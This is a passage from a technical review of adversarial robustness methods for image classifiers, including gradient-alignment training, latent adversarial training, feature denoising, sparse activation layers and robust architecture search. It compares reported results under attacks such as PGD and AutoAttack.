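Penalising only the correct class's map was clearly worse, as expected from the argument about two classes. Int's advantage over adversarial training is harder to trust, because the baseline was unusually weak and the test used 200 images. The adversarially trained network had only 17.0% accuracy at 8/255, whereas Croce and Hein measured 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' network even under AutoAttack. Even the standard network had only 76.5% clean accuracy, when 95% is normal.

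The attack may also have missed some adversarial examples. It left the undefended network with 6% accuracy at budgets of both 8/255 and 10/255, but a larger budget should lower accuracy, and a good attack reduces such networks to zero. On MNIST, where the baseline was strong, adversarial training kept 89.0% accuracy at the training budget, compared with 79.0% for Int and 84.5% for Int2. Boopathy and colleagues did better than adversarial training only at budgets larger than the one used in training.

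### Training towards a given explanation

Stable explanations can still be meaningless to people, so a more direct test is to give the network a meaningful explanation to imitate. Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019) did this in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*. Their loss has one term for the direction of the gradient and one for its size:

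$$L(f_\theta(x),y) \;-\; \lambda_d \cos\big(J_y(x),\, I(x)\big) \;+\; \lambda_m \|J_y(x)\|_2$$

Here $J_y(x)$ is the gradient of the correct class's logit with respect to the pixels, and $I(x)$ is the target map. To make the targets, they averaged an existing network's gradients over 50 noisy copies of each image (SmoothGrad) and set small values to zero. They compared maps from an adversarially trained network with maps from an ordinary one and with maps whose pixels they had scrambled. They tested on CIFAR-10 under 40 steps of PGD.

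| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.00% | 0.74% | 0.01% |
| Penalty on gradient size only | 85.41% | 32.27% | 2.51% |
| Maps from a standard network | 84.39% | 28.00% | 1.84% |
| Scrambled maps from a robust network | 85.70% | 29.19% | 1.87% |
| Maps from a robust network | 85.69% | 46.64% | 14.25% |
| Adversarial training (source of the robust maps) | 90.34% | 59.43% | 25.37% |

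The direction of the gradient clearly matters, since training networks to match the robust network's maps worked much better than penalizing only the gradient's size. In an MNIST experiment that scrambled more and more of each map, robustness declined even though the gradients became smaller. But the networks also matched the maps less well as the scrambling increased, so the experiment doesn't show whether robustness declined because the targets were meaningless or because they were hard to learn.

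The maps from the standard network were made with the same smoothing method, and some highlight sensible regions, such as a bird's head, but they gave no more robustness than scrambled maps did. All the useful targets came from a network that was already robust, so the new network may simply have copied information about which pixels a robust network relies on.

Noack and colleagues reply that smoothed maps worked better than the robust network's raw gradients (14.25% against 8.2% at 8/255). They take this as a sign that more than copying is involved. They may be right, but averaging also removes noise, and a cleaner signal is easier to copy. They don't offer the method as a practical defence, because it first needs an adversarially trained network.

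### Perceptually aligned gradients, in both directions

The robust network's maps looked meaningful because its gradients were perceptually aligned, a property that *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) credits Tsipras and colleagues with first observing in adversarially trained networks. Researchers usually test for this property by running an attack with a large budget towards a chosen class and looking at the resulting image, which becomes grainy on a standard network but starts to look like the chosen class on a robust one. There is no agreed numerical measure, so much of the evidence depends on looking at pictures.

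The effect also occurs without adversarial training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found it in classifiers made robust by randomized smoothing. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found something similar with their gradient penalty, and measured it. In both the penalised and the adversarially trained Swin, gradient strength had a correlation of about +0.56 with edge strength in the image. In the standard network, the correlation was −0.45, so its gradients were concentrated in flat regions. These results all support the claim that robustness makes gradients easier to interpret.

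Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) tested the reverse in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*. They trained networks on unaltered images and rewarded the gradient of each class's logit for pointing in a plausible direction. In the simplest versions, the target for class $c$ is $r_c - x$, which points from the current image $x$ towards an example image $r_c$ of that class. A more principled version uses a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise. From a noisy image $x_t$, such a model can estimate which changes make the image more likely in general and which make it more likely as a member of class $c$. The difference between the two is the target:

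$$\nabla \log p(c \mid x_t) = \nabla \log p(x_t \mid c) - \nabla \log p(x_t)$$

They then ran AutoAttack on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Clean | ℓ2 budget 0.5 | ℓ∞ budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Towards one fixed image per class | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Towards the class average | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Towards the nearest image of the class | 80.65% | 42.12% | 7.51% |
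| Towards the diffusion model's gradient | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

This is the best evidence that training for interpretable gradients can produce robustness. Training used no attacked images, the targets did not come from a robust classifier, and the gains held under AutoAttack. In each column, though, adversarial training with the matching norm gave higher robustness and higher clean accuracy.

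Ganz and colleagues did better than adversarial training in some other settings. On STL, a dataset with only 5,000 training images, the diffusion-based targets gave 43.53% robust accuracy at 4/255, compared with 28.30% for adversarial training. Adding their loss to TRADES on a WideResNet raised robust accuracy from 43.54% to 45.78%, but their TRADES baseline was low. Croce and Hein measured 53.08% for the original TRADES network at practically the same budget.

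It is less clear that the robustness comes from the gradients' meaning. The target $r_c - x$ is the gradient of $-\tfrac12\|x-r_c\|_2^2$, so a network that matched it in size and direction would score each class by the image's distance from its template. Such scores change slowly and steadily as the pixels change, whatever the template depicts. Training constrains only the gradient's direction, but it still pushes the network towards a smooth function. One could test whether meaning matters by replacing each class's template with a fixed pattern of noise and measuring how much robustness remains.

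Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used an even simpler target. Their penalty pushed a Swin's class gradient to match a map of the image's edges, and the network reached 35.02% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack. Since they did not penalise the gradient's size, this also supports the claim that aligned gradients bring some robustness. They hope that an architecture that attends mainly to edges could be robust without special training. But the details of the penalty mattered, and versions based on the loss gradient did not work well. Alignment also does not determine robustness by itself. By the edge measure, this network's class gradients were slightly better aligned than the adversarially trained network's (a correlation of 0.61 against 0.56), but it was 21 points less robust.

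Some networks have image-like gradients or good explanations but very little robustness. Chan and colleagues trained networks whose gradients carry the information needed to reconstruct a natural image, and reported 15.5% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Croce and Hein measured 0.26% for the same networks. Noack and colleagues doubted that this training made the gradients interpretable, so it may not be a clear case of interpretability without robustness. The defence in "Ensemble everything everywhere" is a better example, because attacks on it produced recognisable changes, but stronger attacks removed most of its apparent robustness.

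In *Improving Interpretability via Regularization of Neural Activation Sensitivity*, Moshe, Fidel and colleagues (2022) penalised how much each unit's activation changes when random noise is added to the image. By their measures of explanation quality, which include stability, faithfulness and simplicity, the resulting networks were more interpretable than adversarially trained ones. But their VGG19 network had a robust accuracy of only 13%, compared with 42% for adversarial training. Random noise rarely changes an image in a harmful direction, so a network can learn to ignore it and remain vulnerable to a deliberate attack.

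The better-supported direction also has limits. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* distinguishes weak, "Bayes-aligned" and excessive robustness, which affect gradient alignment and model accuracy differently, so more robustness does not always mean better gradients. A network with recognisable gradients does not necessarily classify images as people do. The November 2026 study by Reznik and colleagues used images designed to make four robust classifiers disagree. Each classifier matched people only 45% to 55% of the time, even on images that all ten viewers classified the same way.

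A single classifier could have scored much higher, since each scored at least 85% when Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed that classifier's predictions. Among 17 other robust models, those with higher robust accuracy did not match people significantly better. All 17 came from the top of a leaderboard, which leaves little variation in which to detect a trend, and the study did not include standard networks. The study therefore doesn't contradict the finding that adversarial training brings gradients closer to human perception. Adversarial training controls a network's predictions only within a small distance of natural photographs, and the generated images were not confined to that region.

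### Attacking hidden layers during training

Adversarial training perturbs only the pixels. In *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019) tested how robust an adversarially trained network is to perturbations of its hidden layers. They split the network at layer $i$ into $h_i$, which computes the hidden representation, and $g_i$, which turns it into a prediction. For each layer, they set the perturbation budget in proportion to how far ordinary pixel attacks move that layer's values, then attacked $g_i$ directly with PGD.

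The second parts were less robust than the network as a whole. Their accuracy under attack generally fell with depth but partly recovered in the last few layers. Kumari and colleagues concluded that the hidden layers were a weak point that further training could repair.

This diagnosis may overstate the problem. The hidden budget lets every value in the layer change by the full amount at once, in any combination, but a change to the pixels can produce only some of those combinations. An attacker who can alter only the image may therefore be unable to exploit some weaknesses of $g_i$. Strengthening $g_i$ is still a reasonable goal, because if both parts barely amplify small changes, the whole network can't amplify them much either.

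Their method, latent adversarial training, takes an adversarially trained network and trains it for a few more epochs on two attacks together:

$$\omega\, L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big) + (1-\omega)\, L\big(g_i(h_i(x)+\eta),\, y\big)$$

PGD computes both the pixel perturbation $\delta$ and the hidden perturbation $\eta$, and $\omega$ sets the balance between them. One control used ordinary adversarial training for the same number of epochs, and another replaced $\eta$ with random noise. The table shows accuracy under 100 steps of PGD, with clean accuracy in brackets.

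| Dataset | More adversarial training | Random hidden noise | Latent adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.19% (87.27%) | 46.41% (87.31%) | 53.04% (87.80%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.21% (60.38%) | 21.86% (60.27%) | 26.41% (60.94%) |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 53.52% (91.88%) | 53.96% (92.45%) | 59.97% (91.65%) |
| Restricted ImageNet | 16.04% (91.83%) | 17.32% (91.59%) | 20.11% (89.86%) |

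The controls rule out extra training time and noise alone as explanations. The CIFAR-10 gain of almost seven points took only two epochs and did not reduce clean accuracy.

Most of that gain held up under AutoAttack, a stronger test. Croce and Hein measured 49.12% accuracy for the CIFAR-10 network, about four points less than Kumari and colleagues had reported but still five points above Mądry and colleagues' network. That makes it one of the more durable improvements to come from examining hidden layers. But good adversarial training could match it at the time without hidden-layer attacks. In the same tests, a network trained that way by Engstrom and colleagues scored 49.25%.

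Hidden-layer attacks may be more useful against threats that the trainer did not foresee. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, perturbed only a hidden layer and dropped the pixel attack entirely:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\eta_i\|_p\le\varepsilon} L\big(g(h(x_i)+\eta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

They reasoned that late layers represent concepts more compactly than pixels do, so a small perturbation there can trigger a failure even if nobody knows which image would cause it. They first planted eight trojans in an ImageNet classifier by training it to give a wrong label whenever a trigger appeared. They then trained it for one epoch on clean data with pixel attacks, hidden-layer attacks or random hidden-layer noise, and tested it on the trojans and on 18 kinds of attack that were not used in training.

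At every level of clean accuracy, the most robust version came from training on hidden-layer attacks. Casper and colleagues summarised the trade-off as the area under the curve of the best available combinations of clean and robust accuracy. Hidden-layer training improved this area 68% more than pixel-based training did, both for the unfamiliar attacks and for trojans triggered by a patch, but only 1.5% more for trojans triggered by natural features. Training on pixel attacks made most versions less robust to the unfamiliar attacks. The tests deliberately excluded FGSM and PGD, so they did not measure robust accuracy under the standard budgets. The researchers also applied the method to language models.

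### Disentangled representations

Researchers can also try to train a network to separate the properties it encodes in a hidden representation, so that one coordinate tracks an object's shape, another its colour and another the lighting. A classifier could then ignore the lighting coordinate, and an attack that altered only that coordinate could not change the classifier's prediction.

This does not protect the coordinates that the classifier does use. If a change of 8/255 per pixel can move the shape coordinate from "cat" to "dog", the classifier fails even if shape and colour are cleanly separated. Orthogonal features have the same limitation. In Ilyas and colleagues' account, non-robust features can also predict the label well, so a method that sorts information by its relevance to the label would keep them.

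Disentangling therefore has to be combined with a method that limits how far small pixel changes can move each coordinate, such as adversarial training or a gradient penalty. A fair evaluation compares the combination with that method alone, and the extra gain can be small, as it was for Kim and colleagues' FSR module on CIFAR-100.

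## Designing layers that filter or sparsify features

A training penalty only encourages a network to suppress harmful changes in its hidden layers. A designer can also build the suppression into the architecture by adding a layer that averages, rounds off or discards part of the representation. Such layers add little computation, but they also change the gradients that attackers use to find adversarial examples. A network can therefore appear more robust when adversarial examples have only become harder to find.

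### Averaging away noise in feature maps

In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) first looked at individual channels of an ordinary ImageNet classifier. For a clean photograph of a digital clock, one channel was active mainly where the picture had meaningful content. For an attacked copy, which the network labelled "space heater", the same channel was also active across the background. They treated these extra activations as noise and borrowed a denoising method from image processing called non-local means, which replaces each value with an average over similar places anywhere in the picture.

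Let $x_i$ be the list of channel values at position $i$ of a hidden layer. The denoising block computes

$$y_i = \frac{1}{C(x)}\sum_j f(x_i,x_j)\,x_j, \qquad f(x_i,x_j) = e^{\theta(x_i)^\top \phi(x_j)/\sqrt d}, \qquad z_i = x_i + V y_i$$

Here $\theta$ and $\phi$ are learned linear maps, $d$ is the number of channels, and $C(x)$ makes the weights add up to 1. The learned matrix $V$ mixes the averaged channels, and the next layer receives $z_i$. The averaging step is the same computation as self-attention in a transformer.

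Suppose a channel has a spurious activation of 3 at one background position. If 90% of the weight falls on other background positions, where the channel is 0, the average is 0.3. At a position on the clock, similar positions also have activations of 3, so the average is 3. If $V$ passes the average on unchanged, the block adds it to the original activation and outputs 3.3 for the background and 6 for the clock. The noise remains, but it is now about half as strong as the signal instead of equally strong.

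Xie and colleagues added four of these blocks to a ResNet-152 and compared it with the same network without them. They trained both networks adversarially in the same way, using 30 steps of PGD at 16/255.

| Test on ImageNet | Without blocks | With four blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 62.32% | 65.30% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 52.5% | 55.7% |
| PGD, 2,000 steps | 39.2% | 42.6% |

These attacks aim at a randomly chosen wrong class. With 1,000 classes, that is much harder than aiming at the closest class, so the scores are not comparable with RobustBench's.

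Clean accuracy rose by three points, almost as much as robust accuracy did. The blocks may therefore have improved adversarial training in general rather than filtering out attacks. They didn't help networks with ordinary training, whose clean accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of the baseline.

The controls are good. Blocks without averaging, which keep only the learned matrix $V$ and the connection around it, did worse than every denoising version with the same number of parameters. Adding four standard blocks of layers also helped less than denoising, although it made the network deeper. Even a plain 3 × 3 average did better than both, so extra capacity is not the main explanation. But averaging alone is not enough. Without $V$, accuracy under 100 steps of PGD fell from 45.5% to 36.8%, and under ten steps it was slightly below that of the network with no blocks.

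The gain also appeared under black-box attacks. Xie and colleagues used the five best attacks from a 2017 competition, with perturbations of up to 32/255, and counted an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all five. Accuracy was 43.1% without blocks, 44.1% with blocks that do no averaging and 46.4% with non-local averaging. Local filters scored 43.6% to 44.4%, about the same as no averaging. Liao and colleagues' denoiser, which had won the defence side of the 2017 competition, scored 0.04%. In the 2018 competition, a larger network with a denoising block after every residual block came first with 50.6% against 48 unknown attackers, ten points ahead of the runner-up.

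Xie and colleagues stress that the attacker can send gradients through the blocks, because every part is differentiable. This is necessary for a fair test of the white-box gain, but it doesn't guarantee one. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes classifiers with an added front end that was also convolutional and differentiable, with a connection around it. These classifiers were surprisingly resistant to PGD and to the gradient attacks in AutoAttack, which the paper attributes to gradient masking.

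Gradient masking is less likely here because the gain stayed at about three points as PGD went from 10 to 2,000 steps, and was about the same size when the attackers had no gradients. Still, the strongest white-box test was PGD, because AutoAttack did not exist yet, and the blocks' designers ran all the controls. RobustBench provides no later check on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, because its lists for those datasets do not include feature denoising.

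### Keeping only the largest activations

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, changed only the activation function. In place of ReLU, each layer keeps its $k$ largest outputs and sets the rest to zero:

$$\phi_k(y)_j = \begin{cases} y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest entries of } y\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In the most robust networks that Xiao and colleagues trained, $k$ is 10% of the layer's outputs. Superposition gives one reason to want such sparse layers, since an attacker has fewer small contributions to add up. But Xiao and colleagues said openly that they wanted to destroy the gradients.

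Suppose a layer outputs 3.00, 2.00 and 1.99, and $k$ is 2. Raising the last value by 0.02 makes it 2.01, so it replaces the 2.00 among the winners. If the next layer has a weight of 0 for the first value, +1 for the second and −1 for the third, its result jumps from 2.00 to −2.01. Gradients don't reflect this jump. Xiao and colleagues proved that in a wide enough layer with random weights, even a small change to the input almost certainly changes the set of winners. They argue that training still works because each weight update changes the winners for only a few training images, so the average loss barely changes.

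On CIFAR-10, they reported that a ResNet-18's lowest accuracy across their attacks rose from 0.0% to 13.1% with standard training and from 43.6% to 50.7% with adversarial training, although the adversarially trained network's clean accuracy fell from 83.5% to 78.9%. They didn't know of any smooth approximation that an attacker could substitute for the activation function, and expected the errors of any such approximation to build up from layer to layer.

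Tramèr and colleagues found a way around this without approximating the layer. They first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of 40. The loss jumped up and down, and PGD seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. A plot showed that this happened because the network's output consisted of tiny plateaus. Changing the input by less than 0.1% was enough to cross from one plateau to another, so the gradient at any point described only the plateau it was on.

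Their attack averages over many plateaus to find the overall slope:

$$g(x) \propto \sum_{j} \big[\nabla_x L(x+\delta_j) + \nabla_x L(x-\delta_j)\big], \qquad \delta_j \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

The attack took 100 steps and used 20,000 noisy copies of the image per step, with a noise standard deviation $\sigma$ of 8/255. Computing these two million gradients per image takes a lot of compute but no new technique. Accuracy fell to 0% for the network with standard training and to 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

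The activation function therefore made adversarial training ineffective, though the same training would have given an ordinary network over 40% accuracy under attack. As with thermometer encoding, the attack used during training was too weak to make the network robust to stronger ones. Tramèr and colleagues also suspect that the jumps create new adversarial examples where a smooth network would be correct with high confidence.

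There were earlier warning signs. The only black-box attacks in the original tests computed perturbations on one network and applied them to another, which often fails because even networks with the same architecture can differ greatly internally. Attacks that query the defended network do better. RobustBench lists a DenseNet-121 with this activation function at 18.50% robust accuracy under standard AutoAttack, and at 7.40% after one run of its PGD attack and 30 restarts of Square Attack.

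These results count against the idea that sparse activations are enough for robustness, since nearly every attack succeeded even though 90% of each layer's outputs were zero. A sparse layer whose outputs change smoothly with its input might still be robust. In the layers tested here, a small perturbation can swap one set of active units for another, which may offset the attacker's disadvantage of having fewer units to work with.

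### MeanSparse

MeanSparse (2024) removes small variations instead of small values. It goes into a network that adversarial training has already made robust, and needs no retraining. For each channel, it uses the mean activation $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ over the training images, and replaces every activation $a$ close to the mean with the mean itself:

$$a' = \begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |a-\mu| \le \alpha\sigma\\ a & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

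The idea is that variations near the mean carry little information about the class, but an attacker can exploit them. The designer picks an $\alpha$ that hardly affects clean accuracy.

Take a channel with a mean of 0.50 and a threshold $\alpha\sigma$ of 0.10, and suppose an attack raises each of five activations by 0.06:

| Clean value | Layer's output | Attacked value | Layer's output | Change in output |
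|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.64 | +0.14 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.96 | +0.06 |
| −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.14 | −0.14 | +0.06 |

The layer blocks the attack on the two values that stay inside the band. But it more than doubles the change in the value that crosses the threshold, and it leaves the changes in the two values outside the band as they were. An attacker who knows about the layer would concentrate on values near the threshold. This is difficult to do with ordinary gradients, because the layer's output is constant inside the band, so its gradient there is zero.

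Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, the method that defeated thermometer encoding, gets around this. The simplest stand-in for the backward pass is a layer that passes its input on unchanged. RobustBench records the results of PGD attacks with this change for three networks:

| Network | Without MeanSparse | With it, AutoAttack | With it, tailored attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
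| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

The layer reduced clean accuracy by less than 0.1 points each time, so it seemed to add one to two points with almost no downside. Under the tailored attack, all three networks score lower with the layer than without it. Two score about half a point lower, which could be considered a tie. The third scores 2.1 points lower, which is harder to dismiss, and the amplification at the threshold is a plausible cause.

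The leaderboard has a similar case with a very different layer, a neural ODE block, which computes its output by solving a differential equation. Adding the block to an adversarially trained WideResNet-70-16 raised its measured robust accuracy from 66.56% to 71.28% under AutoAttack. Including perturbations computed on the original network, without the block, lowered the score to 64.20%, below the original network's.

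### Sparse principal components

All the scores so far are upper bounds that a better attack could lower. For very simple models, one can prove a lower bound instead. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, 2025) proves such a bound for a layer that compresses the image before classification.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions, or components, along which the training images vary most, then describes each image by its coordinates along them. An ordinary component combines all the pixels, whereas a sparse one uses only a few. In the MNIST experiments, each sparse component used about 5% of an image's pixels, or 39 of 784.

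Let $W$ be the matrix whose rows are the components, and suppose a linear classifier with weights $u$ and offset $b$ reads the coordinates $Wx$. With labels $y=\pm1$, the margin is $m(x) = y(u^\top W x + b)$, which is positive when the classifier is right. Changing every pixel by at most $\varepsilon$ changes the score by at most $\varepsilon\|W^\top u\|_1$, so no attack can succeed as long as

$$\varepsilon < \frac{m(x)}{\|W^\top u\|_1}$$

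The certificate is exact, because an attacker who moves each pixel by $\varepsilon$ in its harmful direction achieves the maximum change. For ℓ2 attacks, the ℓ2 norm of $W^\top u$ replaces the ℓ1 norm. With more than two classes, the same condition must hold for the gap between the winning class and each of the others.

The list $W^\top u$ contains each pixel's final weight. Suppose one classifier gives all 784 pixels a weight of 0.05, and another gives 49 pixels a weight of 0.2 and ignores the rest. Both lists have an ℓ2 norm of 1.4, but their ℓ1 norms are 39.2 and 9.8. For an image with a margin of 2, the certified ℓ∞ budget is therefore 0.051 for the dense classifier and 0.204 for the sparse one. The certified ℓ2 budget is 1.43 for both, so concentrating the weights doesn't help against an ℓ2 attacker.

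Sparse components don't guarantee sparse pixel weights. With 100 components of 39 pixels each, there are about five component weights per pixel, and the classifier can combine the components into a dense set of pixel weights. Steunou and colleagues acknowledge that the margin may also shrink.

Their case for non-linear classifiers is weaker still. They multiply how much the classifier can stretch a small change by how much $W$ can, and argue that sparsity reduces the second factor. But in their formulation, every component has length 1 under both methods. Ordinary components are also at right angles to each other, so the maximum ℓ2 stretch of $W$ is exactly 1. Sparse components can overlap, which can only increase that maximum.

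Steunou and colleagues' main experiments use a non-linear classifier with two hidden layers, which the exact certificates don't cover. The tests are also small, using MNIST and a set of 12,000 greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures that the network sorts into airplanes and frogs. On MNIST, under a one-step attack at a budget of 0.1, the sparse version kept its accuracy above 95%, while the ordinary PCA version fell below 80%. At 0.2, the sparse version still had about 70% accuracy, while the other was close to guessing. The gap was wider under 40 steps of PGD, but the sparse version had only a slight advantage under Square Attack. All the comparisons are with ordinary PCA, and adversarial training is left for future work. The experiments therefore support using sparse rather than dense components on easy tasks, but they don't show whether either would be useful in a serious defence.

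### Measured faults and pictures of faults

Few of these layers were designed in response to a measured fault in a representation. Two exceptions are Zheng and colleagues' switch to average pooling and Liao and colleagues' denoiser. The switch gained only about one point on CIFAR-10, and the denoiser fell to 0% accuracy once an attack used its gradients, so a remedy can fail even when the fault it targets is real.

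Feature denoising was motivated by a picture of noisy feature maps. Xie and colleagues say that this noise is easy to see but difficult to measure, because adding a denoising block and retraining changes the scale of all the features. They show feature maps from attacked images before and after denoising, and the denoised maps are much cleaner. But the denoised maps show only the average $y_i$, while the next layer receives $x_i + Vy_i$, which still includes the noisy input $x_i$. An average over similar positions nearly always looks cleaner than its input, so the maps would look much the same even if the blocks did nothing for robustness. The evidence that the blocks improve robustness comes from comparing them with blocks that skip the averaging.

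Xiao and colleagues designed the k-winners-take-all defense first, then plotted the loss around an image and presented its jagged surface as the reason attacks fail. The plot was misleading because the jagged surface does make gradient attacks fail, but adversarial examples can still exist. Tramèr and colleagues used the same kind of plot to work out how to attack the network.

A better test would attack the finished network with a method built for that network, measure the supposed fault under that attack, and check whether the images on which the fault shrank are the ones that became robust. None of the layers in this section has been tested this way.

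### Compared with data and model size

The gains from these layers look small compared with those from training the same kind of network on more images. RobustBench allows some fairly clean comparisons because several projects trained networks that differ only in data or only in size. Each pair of data or size scores in the table comes from a single project.

| Change | Dataset | Before | After |
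|---|---|---|---|
| Four denoising blocks (2,000-step PGD) | ImageNet | 39.2% | 42.6% |
| MeanSparse on the leading network | CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on the leading network | CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 42.25% |
| Extra training images, WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10 | 57.14% | 65.87% |
| Extra training images, WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-100 | 30.03% | 36.88% |
| PreActResNet-18 to WideResNet-70-16, same images | CIFAR-10 | 58.50% | 66.10% |
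| WideResNet-28-10 to WideResNet-70-16, same images | CIFAR-100 | 38.77% | 42.66% |

Extra images added seven to nine points, and a much larger network added four to eight, but both require far more computation than a filter. Denoising blocks may well be an efficient use of computation. In Xie and colleagues' tests, going from a ResNet-101 to a ResNet-152 raised accuracy under ten steps of PGD from 49.7% to 52.5%, and increased the training time from about 38 to 52 hours on 128 graphics processors. Adding four denoising blocks to the ResNet-152 then raised accuracy slightly more than the 51 extra layers had. If the gain holds up under stronger attacks, a well-chosen layer can improve robustness about as much as added depth, at least for networks of that size.

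Training for longer is a less reliable way to improve robustness, because of the late overfitting that made CIFS look better than it was. It probably helps only when there are new images to train on.

Increasing network size also helps only up to a point. With one million synthetic images, going from a WideResNet-28-10 to a WideResNet-70-16 raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 60.73% to 64.20%, but a WideResNet-106-16 added only another 0.4 points.

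## Choosing and searching for robust architectures

Each increase in a network's size improves robustness less than the one before, so the arrangement of its layers may matter as much as their number. Neural architecture search chooses the arrangement automatically. It needs a search space (the set of networks it may build), a method for picking candidates from that set, and a score for ranking them.

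The most direct way to score a candidate architecture is to measure its robust accuracy after adversarial training, but this takes a lot of computation. With seven steps of PGD, each weight update takes eight gradient computations instead of one. Training 1,000 candidates for 200 epochs each would take about as much computation as 1.6 million epochs of ordinary training. A faster measurement inside the network could replace most of this work if it predicted which candidates would turn out robust. Interpretability could help because someone who knew what makes a hidden representation fragile could search for architectures without that property.

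### Feature flow in RobNets

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *When NAS Meets Robustness*, reduced the computation needed to compare architectures by sharing weights. They adversarially trained one supernet, a large network that contains every candidate as a part, then drew 1,000 candidates from it and trained each for only three more epochs. Each candidate repeats a small group of layers called a cell. Candidates differ in whether two points in the cell are connected by a convolution, a plain copy, both or neither.

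Robust accuracy averaged 50.3% and was higher for densely connected cells. Given only the list of connections, a linear classifier separated the 300 most robust candidates from the 300 least robust with 98.7% accuracy on its own training data, and almost all its weights were positive. But denser cells also tend to contain more convolutions, and therefore more parameters, so their higher robustness may be partly due to their size.

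Guo and colleagues then let every cell in a network be different. This made the search space far too large to sample in the same way, so they looked for an internal measure that could rule out bad candidates early. For cell $l$, let $F^{in}_{s,t}$ and $F^{out}_{s,t}$ be the lists of channel values entering and leaving the cell at position $(s,t)$ of an $h \times w$ grid. The flow matrix, and its average squared distance between $N$ clean images $x$ and their attacked copies $x'$, are

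$$G_l(x) = \frac{1}{hw}\sum_{s,t} F^{in}_{s,t}\,(F^{out}_{s,t})^\top, \qquad D_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \|G_l(x)-G_l(x')\|_2^2$$

Each entry of $G_l$ is the product of one input channel and one output channel, averaged over positions. Suppose a cell has one input channel, one output channel and two positions. Inputs of 1 and 2 with outputs of 3 and 0 give an entry of (1 × 3 + 2 × 0)/2 = 1.5. If an attack barely changes the inputs but swaps the outputs, the entry becomes about 3 and the squared distance is about 2.25, although the output channel's average activation is the same as before.

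In a sample of 50 networks, those with larger distances in their deeper cells had larger gaps between clean and robust accuracy. But the gap is a poor target, because a network that ignores the image has no gap and a distance of zero, yet its accuracy is 10%. The distance in a deep cell may also just reflect that the attack succeeded, like other changes measured close to the output.

After discarding candidates with large distances, Guo and colleagues chose a network they call RobNet-free. It kept 52.57% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD at 8/255, compared with 49.24% for RobNet-large, a slightly bigger network that repeats one cell. The two networks come from different search spaces, so the comparison doesn't show how much the flow matrix contributed.

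### Curvature in AdvRush

Penalties on the input gradient work less well at larger budgets because the loss can curve upward away from the image. Mok, Na and colleagues (2021), in *AdvRush*, searched for architectures whose loss has little of this curvature. Near an image, the loss is approximately

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + g^\top\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

where $g$ is the gradient and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the pixels. Its largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$, is the curvature in the most curved direction. If $\lambda_{\max}$ is 8, a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 0.5 can add ½ × 8 × 0.25 = 1 to the loss, on top of whatever the gradient adds.

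For a CIFAR-10 image, $H$ has more than nine million entries. Mok and colleagues avoided computing it by measuring how much the gradient changes over a short step of length $h$:

$$R = \|\nabla_x L(x+hz) - \nabla_x L(x)\|, \qquad z = \frac{\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x))}{\|\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x))\|}$$

They added this penalty to DARTS, a search method that puts every allowed operation on every connection and gives each operation an adjustable weight. Gradient descent changes these weights to lower the loss on held-out images plus $\gamma R$, where $\gamma$ sets the penalty's strength. The search then keeps the operations with the largest weights. They trained the resulting network from scratch.

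The theoretical support comes from Zhao and colleagues, who found a high correlation between $\lambda_{\max}$ and the worst-case loss. However, they compared different weights in one architecture, while a search has to compare architectures. Mok and colleagues plotted the loss around images and found it smoother for their network, but they compared their network with only one other searched network.

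According to the supplement to *AdvRush* (2021), plain DARTS, which has no curvature penalty, found a network with 52.03% accuracy under 20-step PGD after adversarial training. With the penalty and the same 60 epochs of search, the figure was 53.07%, and clean accuracy rose from 84.01% to 87.30%. Multiplying the penalty's weight $\gamma$ by 100 raised robust accuracy only from 52.70% to 53.67%. Curvature seems to be a useful guide for the search, but it adds only about one percentage point of robust accuracy.

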